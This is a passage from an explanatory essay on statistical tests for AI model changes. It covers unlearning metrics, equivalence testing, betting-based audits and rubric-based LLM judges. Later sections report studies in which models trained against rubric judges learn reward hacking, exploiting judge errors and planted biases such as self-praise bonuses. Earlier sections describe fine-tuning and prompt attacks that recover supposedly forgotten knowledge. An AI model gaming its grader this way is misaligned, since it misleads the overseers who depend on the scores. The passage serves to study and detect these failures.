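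For refusals, a sensitive test could react more to a harmless change in wording than to occasional harmful answers. If the changed model began every refusal with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sorry", the extra word would shift all the later tokens, and most would no longer match. But the MMD, like KL divergence, would hardly change if the model occasionally explained how to pick the lock.

One solution is to choose a kernel that measures only the difference of interest. Gao and colleagues point out that a kernel can record whether each response passes an automatic check. If the check is whether a refusal contains a lecture, the test compares how often the two models lecture and ignores how they apologise, but it also ignores everything else, including any lock-picking instructions.

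## How far can a passing score be trusted?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget two invented authors. The developer compares it with a retrained model on 40 questions about them and finds no statistically significant difference. The models may still behave differently. A test can miss a difference because the difference is small or because the sample is too small, and the developer can't tell which from the p-value alone.

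The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test behind TOFU's forget quality is easier to pass with fewer questions. If D, the largest gap between the two score distributions, is 0.2, p is about 0.40 with 40 questions per model and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 400. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the largest observed gap that passes is 0.3 with 40 questions and 0.095 with 400. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to ask few questions.

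The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a limit on how large a difference a small sample could hide. For n independent scores, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − a that the observed distribution is nowhere further from the true one than

√( ln(2/a) / 2n )

Setting a to 0.025 for each model gives 95 per cent confidence in both bounds at once. With 40 questions, each observed distribution could be off by 0.234. These errors could be in opposite directions, so the true gap could be as large as about 0.47 even if the observed gap is zero. With 400 questions, it could be as large as about 0.15. The real error is usually smaller than the bound. But to use the bound to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true gap is below 0.1, a developer would need nearly 900 questions and an observed gap of zero.

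The KS test also assumes that the two sets of scores are independent, but developers normally put the same questions to both models. A question that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other, which makes the two distributions look more alike than separate samples would. The p-value then tends to be too high, so the changed model passes too easily. A developer can avoid this by keeping the scores paired by question. If the models don't differ, swapping their scores on a question shouldn't matter, so the developer can swap them on randomly chosen questions, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the gap between the distributions is at least as large as the original one.

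A second kind of dependence is harder to fix. The 40 questions in the example cover only two people, so they provide less evidence than 40 questions about 40 people. This dependence also affects the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound.

These problems have affected published conclusions. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) counts a p-value of at least 0.05 as good forgetting. It describes the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution, but a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if they do. On Llama 2, gradient ascent and a variant of it passed when the task was to forget two authors, with p-values of 0.77 and 0.40. The second p-value corresponds to a gap of exactly 0.2. Both models were useless, with a model utility of zero. When the task was to forget ten authors (200 questions), both p-values fell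 below one in a million.

Al Mahmud and colleagues' method first trains a model on a copy of the data in which a program has randomly replaced revealing words, then fine-tunes it on the real retain set. With Llama 2, its p-value was 0.9999 for forgetting two authors, 0.87 for ten and 0.18 for twenty. The decline puzzled the researchers, because the responses seemed equally well forgotten, and they suggested that a larger model might magnify small local differences. A simpler explanation is sample size, since the same gap gives a lower p-value in a larger sample. Working backwards from the p-values, the gap was about 0.075 for two authors, 0.06 for ten and less than 0.1 for twenty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance that they report, also hardly changed, staying between 0.007 and 0.0082.

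### Showing that a difference is small enough

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that two things are alike. Drug regulators use it for generic medicines. A manufacturer normally has to compare how much of the drug the body absorbs from the copy and from the original, and show that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 80 and 125 per cent. Finding no significant difference in a trial of six people wouldn't be enough to win approval.

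A developer can apply the same rule to refusals. Suppose the standard is a prompted model, and the changed model's rate of lecturing must be within five percentage points of the prompted model's. In 200 refusals from each, the prompted model lectures in 10 per cent and the changed model in 12 per cent. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.52). But the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to 7.1 points, so the true difference could exceed five points and the developer hasn't shown equivalence.

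If the rates stay the same in a sample of 2,000 refusals from each model, both results reverse. The ordinary test finds a significant difference, with p at about 0.04. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the changed model lectures slightly more, but by an amount the developer has already decided to accept.

Statisticians call the usual version of this procedure two one-sided tests. One is used to rule out a difference of five points or more, and the other to rule out minus five or less. Each has a 5 per cent chance of error, and running both is equivalent to checking whether a 90 per cent interval fits inside the tolerance.

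The same approach works for the gap between two score distributions. The developer can add the margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound to the observed gap and claim success only if the total is within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.25, a developer with 400 questions needs an observed gap of no more than about 0.10. With 40 questions, the margin alone is 0.47, so even an observed gap of zero would fail. This rule makes success harder to claim with a small sample, which gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

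### An alarm for unwanted changes

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) places the burden of proof on showing that a model's behaviour has changed too much. The test is intended for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model and worries about disturbing unrelated behaviour, or for a regulator who has certified a model and can check the deployed version only by sending it prompts. The auditor gives the same prompts to the original and current models, and a program scores each response from 0 to 1 for a property such as toxicity. The audit assumes that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most a tolerance, ε, and raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that the distance is larger.

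The evidence builds up like a gambler's winnings. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the models differ. A small neural network, φ, gives each possible score a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns from earlier responses to give higher numbers to scores that are typical of the original model. Each new prompt then multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(current model's score)) / e^ε

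Suppose φ gives 0.2 to mild responses and −0.2 to toxic ones, and ε is zero. If the original model's response is mild and the current model's is toxic, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4. If the original model's response is the toxic one, the stake is multiplied by 0.6, and if both responses are mild or both are toxic, it doesn't change. Nine results of the first kind and none of the second would take the stake from 1 to just over 20.

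If the distance between the models is within the tolerance, the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever φ has learned. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an auditor who raises the alarm at that point has a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. To cap the rate at α instead, the auditor sets the threshold at 1/α.

Dividing by e^ε reduces the stake at each bet, so small differences don't add up to an alarm. With ε at 0.05, the stake loses about 5 per cent of its value on every prompt. Nine wins and no losses in 100 prompts would leave the gambler with only 0.14.

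The auditor can check the stake after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate. Repeating a KS test whenever new data arrive does raise the rate, because each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. Richter and colleagues ran each test 24 times on pairs of outputs from the same model. The betting test gave false alarms in 4.2 per cent of runs for Llama 3 and none for Mistral or Gemma. The repeated KS test gave them in 8.3, 0 and 8.3 per cent of runs respectively. Each of these percentages represents at most two runs, so the theorem is a better reason than the experiment to trust the betting test.

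To measure how well the test detects changes, the researchers fine-tuned each model on unsafe responses and saved ten versions along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, all of which made it more toxic. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five changes in every run. The most toxic of these versions, trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one trained to refuse less. As the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should. For one version, however, false alarms reached 3 runs in 24 at two tolerance settings, which the researchers say could happen by chance.

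If an audit raises no alarm, the model may be within the tolerance, or the auditor may have stopped too soon. This ambiguity is acceptable for a regulator monitoring a certified model who can keep sending prompts. But the absence of an alarm is a poor basis for a developer's claim of success, because a developer who stops after ten prompts will almost always pass.

The alarm also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya, which translates better, the alarm went off within 100 samples in nearly every run. They acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find rare, isolated changes, such as a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave.

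### Who should set the tolerance?

Both kinds of test need a tolerance. Richter and colleagues suggest basing it on variation that people already accept. For toxicity, they measured how far Llama 3's scores moved when they changed its sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness, and got a tolerance of 0.0038. For translation, they measured the effect of adding examples to the prompt and got 0.0072.

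The translation rule worked less well with a larger Llama 3 model. Adding examples to the prompt raised the model's average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance was 0.0604, more than eight times as high. A larger version of Aya scored 0.123, over 50 per cent better than Llama without examples, but the test found no significant difference between them in up to 600 samples. Under this rule, a model whose behaviour depends heavily on the prompt gets a generous tolerance, even though its users might prefer a strict one.

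Variation between models retrained with different random seeds is a natural starting point for judging deletion, but it is a poor measure of harm. If retrained models name Ines Halloran's profession in 1 to 5 per cent of responses, depending on the seed, a changed model that names it in 5 per cent meets the standard for deletion, though she may still think that is too often.

Developers usually know the most about the trade-offs of a stricter tolerance, but they also benefit from a loose one. It therefore makes sense for the people who bear the consequences, or their representatives, to set the limits that matter most. For Halloran's profession, that could be a data protection authority. A product team can decide how many lectures its users will put up with. Whoever sets the tolerance should choose it before seeing the results, in units that people can judge. Most people can form an opinion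 about three extra lectures per hundred refusals, but not about a neural-network distance of 0.0072. Richter and colleagues' estimates of that distance also kept rising for some models as they used more data, so the number means little without the sample size.

Checking a strict limit takes a lot of data. If the limit for lock-picking instructions is one response in a thousand, a developer would need about 3,000 responses with no violations to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below it. Richter and colleagues' test can cover several behaviours at once, but only with one overall tolerance. To give each behaviour its own tolerance, they suggest running several tests and correcting for the added chance of a false alarm.

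### Testing a measure on models with a known history

A strict tolerance helps little if the measure responds to the wrong thing. Researchers can check a measure by testing it on models whose training they control, much as doctors check a blood test on people they already know to be ill or healthy.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues did this with a small Llama model and 20 TOFU authors to forget. They introduced the comparison that Lee and colleagues later used, between 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. The first group learned the facts in different forms, such as biographies or paraphrased questions, and the second trained on similar material without the facts. A measure's score is again the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of models, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

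They also checked whether a measure's results were stable. From about 400 models that had gone through forgetting methods, they kept those that were still useful and had forgotten the material, according to the measure. They then compressed these models to 4 bits, which adds no information about the forget set. If the measure detected more knowledge afterwards, its first result was suspect. Separately, they trained each model on the forget set again and did the same to a retrained model. If the score rose twice as much for the model that had gone through forgetting as for the retrained one, the measure got 0.5 for stability, because the first model had probably kept some of the knowledge.

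The table shows the results for six of the 12 measures. The overall score combines the other three using harmonic means.

| Measure | What it records | Separating the two groups | Stability under compression | Stability under retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
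| Exact memorisation | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for a true answer over a false one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded true answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| LOSS attack | Whether a text's probability gives away that the model trained on it | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

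No measure did well on everything. Paraphrased probability, for instance, was the most stable under retraining but the worst at separating the two groups. The stability scores don't all describe the same models, because each score covers the models that appeared successful on that measure.

Lee and colleagues noticed that the stability scores penalise a measure only when it shows more knowledge after the change. Compression can also damage a model's writing, which lowers its ROUGE score even if the model retains as much knowledge as before, and the original formula doesn't penalise that drop. With a formula that penalised both rises and drops, the stability of ROUGE under retraining was 0.20. For ROUGE on paraphrased questions it was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 in Dorna and colleagues' study.

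Lee and colleagues' own measure copies the changed model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and checks whether the original can still predict the forgotten answer. The score runs from 0, if the knowledge is intact, to 1, if it has gone as completely as in a retrained model. In one example, a model had learned to say "I don't know" instead of naming an author's genre, historical fiction. A simpler internal measure gave 0.80, suggesting that most of the knowledge had gone, but the new one gave 0.21.

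The new measure also came first in the overall comparison, with 0.97 for separating the groups. The researchers were testing their own measure with a formula they had revised, which calls for some scepticism, but they also ran a more demanding check. They applied the measure to three models that had never seen 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the forget set, and the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. This suggests that intermediate scores reflect roughly how much of the forget set a model has never seen, which a comparison of two extreme groups can't establish.

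Results from one kind of model may not apply to another. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a model that handles both images and text. Of 13 measures, the KS test best separated models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't, scoring 0.99, but its overall stability was 0.80. BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that a response shares with the reference answer, ranked first overall, followed by ROUGE-L. The truth ratio's stability under retraining was 0.99, compared with 0.43 in Dorna and colleagues' study and 0.23 in Lee and colleagues'. The formulas and models differed, but a developer would be unwise to trust a measure only because it did well in someone else's experiment.

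### Forgetting too much

A retrained model can still guess some answers, so a method can also remove more than retraining would. This over-forgetting makes the changed model easy to tell apart from a retrained one.

Dorna and colleagues compared eight forgetting methods on three scores. The forgetting score rises as the model shows less knowledge. The privacy score is high when attacks that try to recognise training data work about as well as they would on a retrained model. The utility score measures how useful and fluent the model remains.

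| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| After SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| After NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| After gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| After "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It had by far the highest forgetting score and the lowest privacy score, probably because it made the forgotten text much less probable than similar text the model had never seen. That reveals the forgetting, just as a refusal to discuss Halloran would. Four of the eight methods, including NPO, had a lower privacy score than the original model, which had forgotten nothing.

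SimNPO came closest to the retrained model's forgetting score and ranked first overall. Dorna and colleagues conclude that training should stop once the model has returned to its default behaviour, but a developer without a retrained model will struggle to identify that point. The overall ranking is also flawed because it combines the three scores in a way that always rewards more forgetting. As a result, the retrained model gets only 0.58 out of 1, even though it is the standard, and a method could beat it by becoming less like it.

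The results for images and text have the same problem. Eight of the ten methods that Chen and colleagues tested scored higher for forgetting than the retrained model, which itself scored 0.696, barely above the original model's 0.687. Gradient ascent had the second-highest forgetting score and was the most resistant to attempts to recover the knowledge, but its utility fell to 0.066. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have resisted partly because it could hardly answer anything. Its overall score was still 0.574, because they took an ordinary average of forgetting, resistance and utility. A harmonic mean would have been about 0.17.

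Lee and colleagues' internal measure can't detect over-forgetting, because its score is capped at 1. They advise also checking the model's general abilities, but NPO shows that a model can forget too much and remain useful.

### Tests that teach the model

Some tests try to recover the forgotten knowledge by training the model a little more or by searching for a prompt that draws it out. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a model answered only 29.9 per cent of biology questions correctly after the unlearning method RMU was applied. After training on five examples from outside the forget set, it answered 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4 per cent. Five examples could hardly have taught it that many answers, so it had probably kept most of its knowledge.

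Other cases are less clear, because a test can give the model new information. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, on whom it had never been trained. The researchers attribute this to accidental patterns that the invented authors share, although the model may also have improved at answering multiple-choice questions. Either way, a developer who saw a similar improvement in a changed model could wrongly conclude that it had remembered something.

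Prompts raise the same difficulty. One attack raised a changed model's accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55 per cent by adding 100 specially chosen tokens to the start of every question. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information, while the answers to that many questions would take about 1,430, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers. This is unlikely, because the attackers used fewer than ten questions to find the prompt.

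A follow-up experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to find a prompt. The prompt raised the accuracy of the original Llama model, which had never gone through a forgetting method, from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. It may have passed on information or helped the model use what it already knew, but the improvement can't have come from a failure to forget.

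The answer format also matters. With the 100-token attack, a changed model scored 53.9 per cent when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3 per cent when it had to write out the answer. The researchers also measured the shortest prompt that could draw out a correct answer. When the model only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both made it slightly harder to draw out a correct answer. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU again made this harder for biology, but NPO made it easier than with the original model.

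Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information an attack could add, and report results for several answer formats. A retrained model is also a useful control. If the same attack raises the retrained model's score as much as the changed model's, the attack probably supplied the answers to both, and the changed model may have forgotten them after all.

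## Can a written rubric decide what is acceptable?

A developer can also do without a second model and write down what an acceptable response should do. The first section described a user who feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. A rubric for replies to this user might have six weighted criteria, with negative weights for faults.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
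|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the Earth is round | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges that the user feels low | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives evidence about the Earth's shape | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Invites the user to say more | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees that the Earth is flat | −6 | No | No | Yes |
| Mocks the user | −4 | No | No | No |
| Score | | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Reply A sympathises and points out that ships disappear over the horizon hull first. Reply B corrects the mistake in one friendly line, says that it sounds like a hard week and asks what has been going wrong. Reply C sympathises, agrees that the Earth is flat and asks the same question.

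A judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a formula turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it is

score = (weights of the merits present + weights of the faults avoided) / sum of all the weights

with the minus signs ignored. Reply A gets (5 + 3 + 1 + 6 + 4) / 20 = 0.95. Reply B earns the same score in a different way, because it offers an invitation where A offers evidence. If the developer sets the pass mark at 0.9, both replies pass, although they have few words in common. The rubric fixes a handful of properties and leaves everything else open, and the pass mark serves as the tolerance.

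Under this formula, an irrelevant reply such as a soup recipe would score 0.5, more than reply C, because it avoids both faults. Merits can also make up for faults. If the developer added minor merits worth another 40 points, a reply that had every merit but mocked the user would score 56/60, or 0.93, and pass. It is safer to check for serious faults separately and fail any reply that has one, whatever its merits.

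Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations. Developers who need tens of thousands of rubrics for training often have a language model write them instead. A developer could write similar rubrics for refusals or a new personality.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Whether a reply "mocks the user" may not have one right answer. Suppose a reply says that the Earth is round, like a pizza, and that pizza helps with most things. One reader might find this affectionate, another might find it flippant, and a third can see it either way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases like the third reader's, where a single rater considers more than one rating correct, either because the text lacks context or because nobody has defined the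 property precisely.

Most rating tasks use forced choice, where each rater must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues would rather ask raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Forced choice loses information. Suppose 100 raters judge whether a reply is mocking. In one case, 40 think only "mocking" is right and 60 think only "not mocking" is right. In another, 80 think either answer is reasonable but split evenly when they have to choose, and 20 think only "not mocking" is right. Both cases produce 40 votes for "mocking" and 60 against, but the share of raters who consider "mocking" reasonable is 40 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. A developer who wants to block any reply that most readers could reasonably find mocking would block the reply only in the second case, but couldn't tell from the votes which case it was.

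Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task specifies what raters should do when they are torn. Adding a "maybe" option for exactly those cases would be enough.

The lost information matters when a developer chooses a judge, because developers usually pick the model that agrees most often with people. Suppose people find 30 per cent of replies ambiguous and label them "not mocking" when they have to choose. One judge rates the same replies as ambiguous but labels them "mocking" when it has to choose, so it disagrees with people on 30 per cent of replies even though it identifies the same ambiguity. Another judge never rates a reply as ambiguous but always gives the same label as people. The usual method selects the second judge, and the cautious developer ends up with a model that misses every ambiguous reply.

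In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The usual method sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one selected with response sets. An earlier version, with eight judges, describes one case in which the task was to filter out toxic comments. Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with people's, but it ranked seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first, was 30 per cent less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small.

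These figures depend on an assumption about how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", because the existing data sets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers tried a range of values based on how the judges behaved, which varied widely. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the share ranged from 10 per cent for one judge to 53 per cent for another. The 31 per cent is therefore a worst case under plausible assumptions about people, and nobody has measured how often real raters would accept more than one answer on these tasks. On some tasks, both methods picked the same judge. One forced-choice measure, the KL divergence between the spread of human ratings and the spread of the judge's ratings, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed share reached 20 to 30 per cent.

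A developer who already has forced-choice ratings doesn't need to start again. Collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items was enough to correct the rest almost as well as having response sets for every item. Stating in the rubric how to score doubtful cases takes even less work, and the rule can differ between criteria. For example, a doubtful case could count as a fault when the criterion is dangerous medical advice, but in the reply's favour when it is tone.

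### How consistent is the judge?

A model judge can also give the same response different scores when it rates it more than once. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate the overall quality of responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found inconsistent scores on several tasks that involve judging generated text.

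The scores were generous as well. Each prompt came with a preferred response and a rejected one, and some of the best judges gave the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10, which left little room to score a better response higher. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score than the other in 50.1 per cent of pairs, and an equal or higher score in 92.6 per cent, so the two responses tied in more than 40 per cent of pairs.

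Using the probabilities behind the rating can reduce both problems. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 40 per cent and 8 a probability of 60 per cent, sampling produces a 7 on some runs and an 8 on others, but the weighted average is always 7.6. Weighted averages improved the judges' average accuracy in picking the better of two responses by up to five percentage points. They require access to the judge's token probabilities, and they don't help if the judge is consistently wrong.

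Girrbach and colleagues studied overall ratings. With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions, so it can't give every response a safe 7 or 8. But a rubric requires many verdicts, any of which can be wrong. If a judge gets 92 per cent of verdicts right and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on about 57 per cent of responses graded against ten criteria.

### Training a model against the rubric

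A few wrong verdicts may do little harm when a developer uses a rubric once, to test a finished model. They matter much more if the developer also trains the model to score well on the rubric. During training, the model produces many responses to each prompt, and training reinforces the highest-scoring ones, including any that scored well by mistake. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model's score rises without the improvement it should measure.

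Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about medicine and science. In each subject they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in the training, then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Since only the judges differed, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must come from the judging.

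Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count towards the rate. The table shows the results and how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on the original model's responses.

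| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the model's apparent gains by the end were not real, according to the panel. Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

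A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that a model is getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose the training judge gives 40 false credits in every interval, while real improvements fall from 60 to 20 because the model has learned most of what it can. The rate would still rise from 40 to 67 per cent. The scores are better evidence. The weak judge's kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, which uses different rubrics and a different judge, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept its gain.

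The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, scoring accuracy from 0 to 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 82, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores give good reason to trust the panel over the weak judge, but less reason to assume it is right whenever it disagrees with the strong one. Some of the remaining 15 to 28 per cent may be the panel's mistakes.

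### Three kinds of judging error

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge marked a criterion as met but every panel member disagreed. One language model explained each case in a sentence, and a second model sorted the explanations. The errors fell into three groups of similar size.

In 36 per cent of cases, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. For example, a criterion might require a reply to tell a patient to stop taking a drug and to call a doctor, and the judge might accept a reply that only mentioned the doctor. The judges made this mistake despite instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

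In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the response did not say. For example, it might credit a response with warning that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach when the response only said to take it with food. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted too loose a match for the criterion. It might pass a general remark about taking care with the dose when the criterion was a specific maximum dose of paracetamol.

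The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that criteria of this sort are difficult to check, and that the mistakes are not just quirks of one model. A simple precaution would be to split a two-part criterion into two.

Judges also have biases of taste, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a bias can be enough to cause reward hacking. The researchers planted the biases themselves, using one judge that scored each response normally and a second that added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature. They tested four features (certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular layout) on two sets of tasks, one medical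 and one about following instructions, with a small Qwen model. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set.

The damage could be severe. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, which was worse than not training the model at all. The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones, because training then reinforced it along with the good work. A developer can't count on spotting the problem early, since a habit that starts out in good responses looks harmless. Real biases are likely to be subtler and more complex than a fixed bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would cause this kind of damage, only that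 a bias can.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly could reward bad responses if the rubric left something out. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model's responses with those of the model trained on medical questions under the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it.

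The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale help explain the reversal. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and its overall rating fell by 1.02. Its responses had become almost three times as long and contained more factual claims, more of which were false.

The rubrics did little to discourage this. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that required a response to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria for whether a claim was true or something unwanted was absent. The formula allows negative weights for faults, but no criterion in these training sets had one. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent,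 while the share of truth and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. But the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. Nobody retrained the model with more weight on faults to see whether the decline disappeared.

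The judges "without a rubric" in effect used a short, general one. They were told to rate five qualities (completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety), to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions penalised the faults that the detailed rubrics had neglected. The comparison therefore shows that two reasonable definitions of quality can lead to different judgements of the same model, which is a serious problem for a developer who planned to rely on one of them.

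After training under the strong judge, the model scored higher on HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics but received lower overall ratings from the panel. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards including things, so they may miss some of the same faults. Only people who read whole responses, ideally doctors and patients, could settle which result to believe, and no such readers compared the two models in the study.

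The two comparisons separate two problems with different solutions. If a better judge using the same rubric gives a lower score, the problem is the training judge. If the same judges reach a different verdict without the rubric, the rubric is probably missing something. Improving the judge only partly helps with the second problem. Compared with the weak judge, the strong one roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science, but judges without the rubric still preferred the trained model in only 37.6 per cent of science comparisons.

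### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three expensive judges throughout training isn't always practical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the model in training, which they call the self-internalization gap. It works much like the comparison with a prompted model in context distillation. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the model finds those responses with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

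gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

If the model gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap near zero means the model already responds much as it would with the rubric. The size of the gap is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's response distributions with and without the rubric.

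Across the four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The weak judges' own scores did not show this, because they were still rising at or near the end.

In medicine, the panel scored the original model 0.75 when the model was given the rubric. Without the rubric, the model never reached that score, even after training. A developer might take this as a reason to improve the instructions before training on rubrics, at least where the criteria for each prompt can be written in advance.

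The gap is useful for deciding when to stop training, though it made little difference to the score in this study. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13 per cent below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below when stopping at the training judge's highest score. The gap also can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it measures how closely the model follows the rubric. With the strong judges, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the original model to the trained ones when it judged without the rubric.

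### Changing which criteria count

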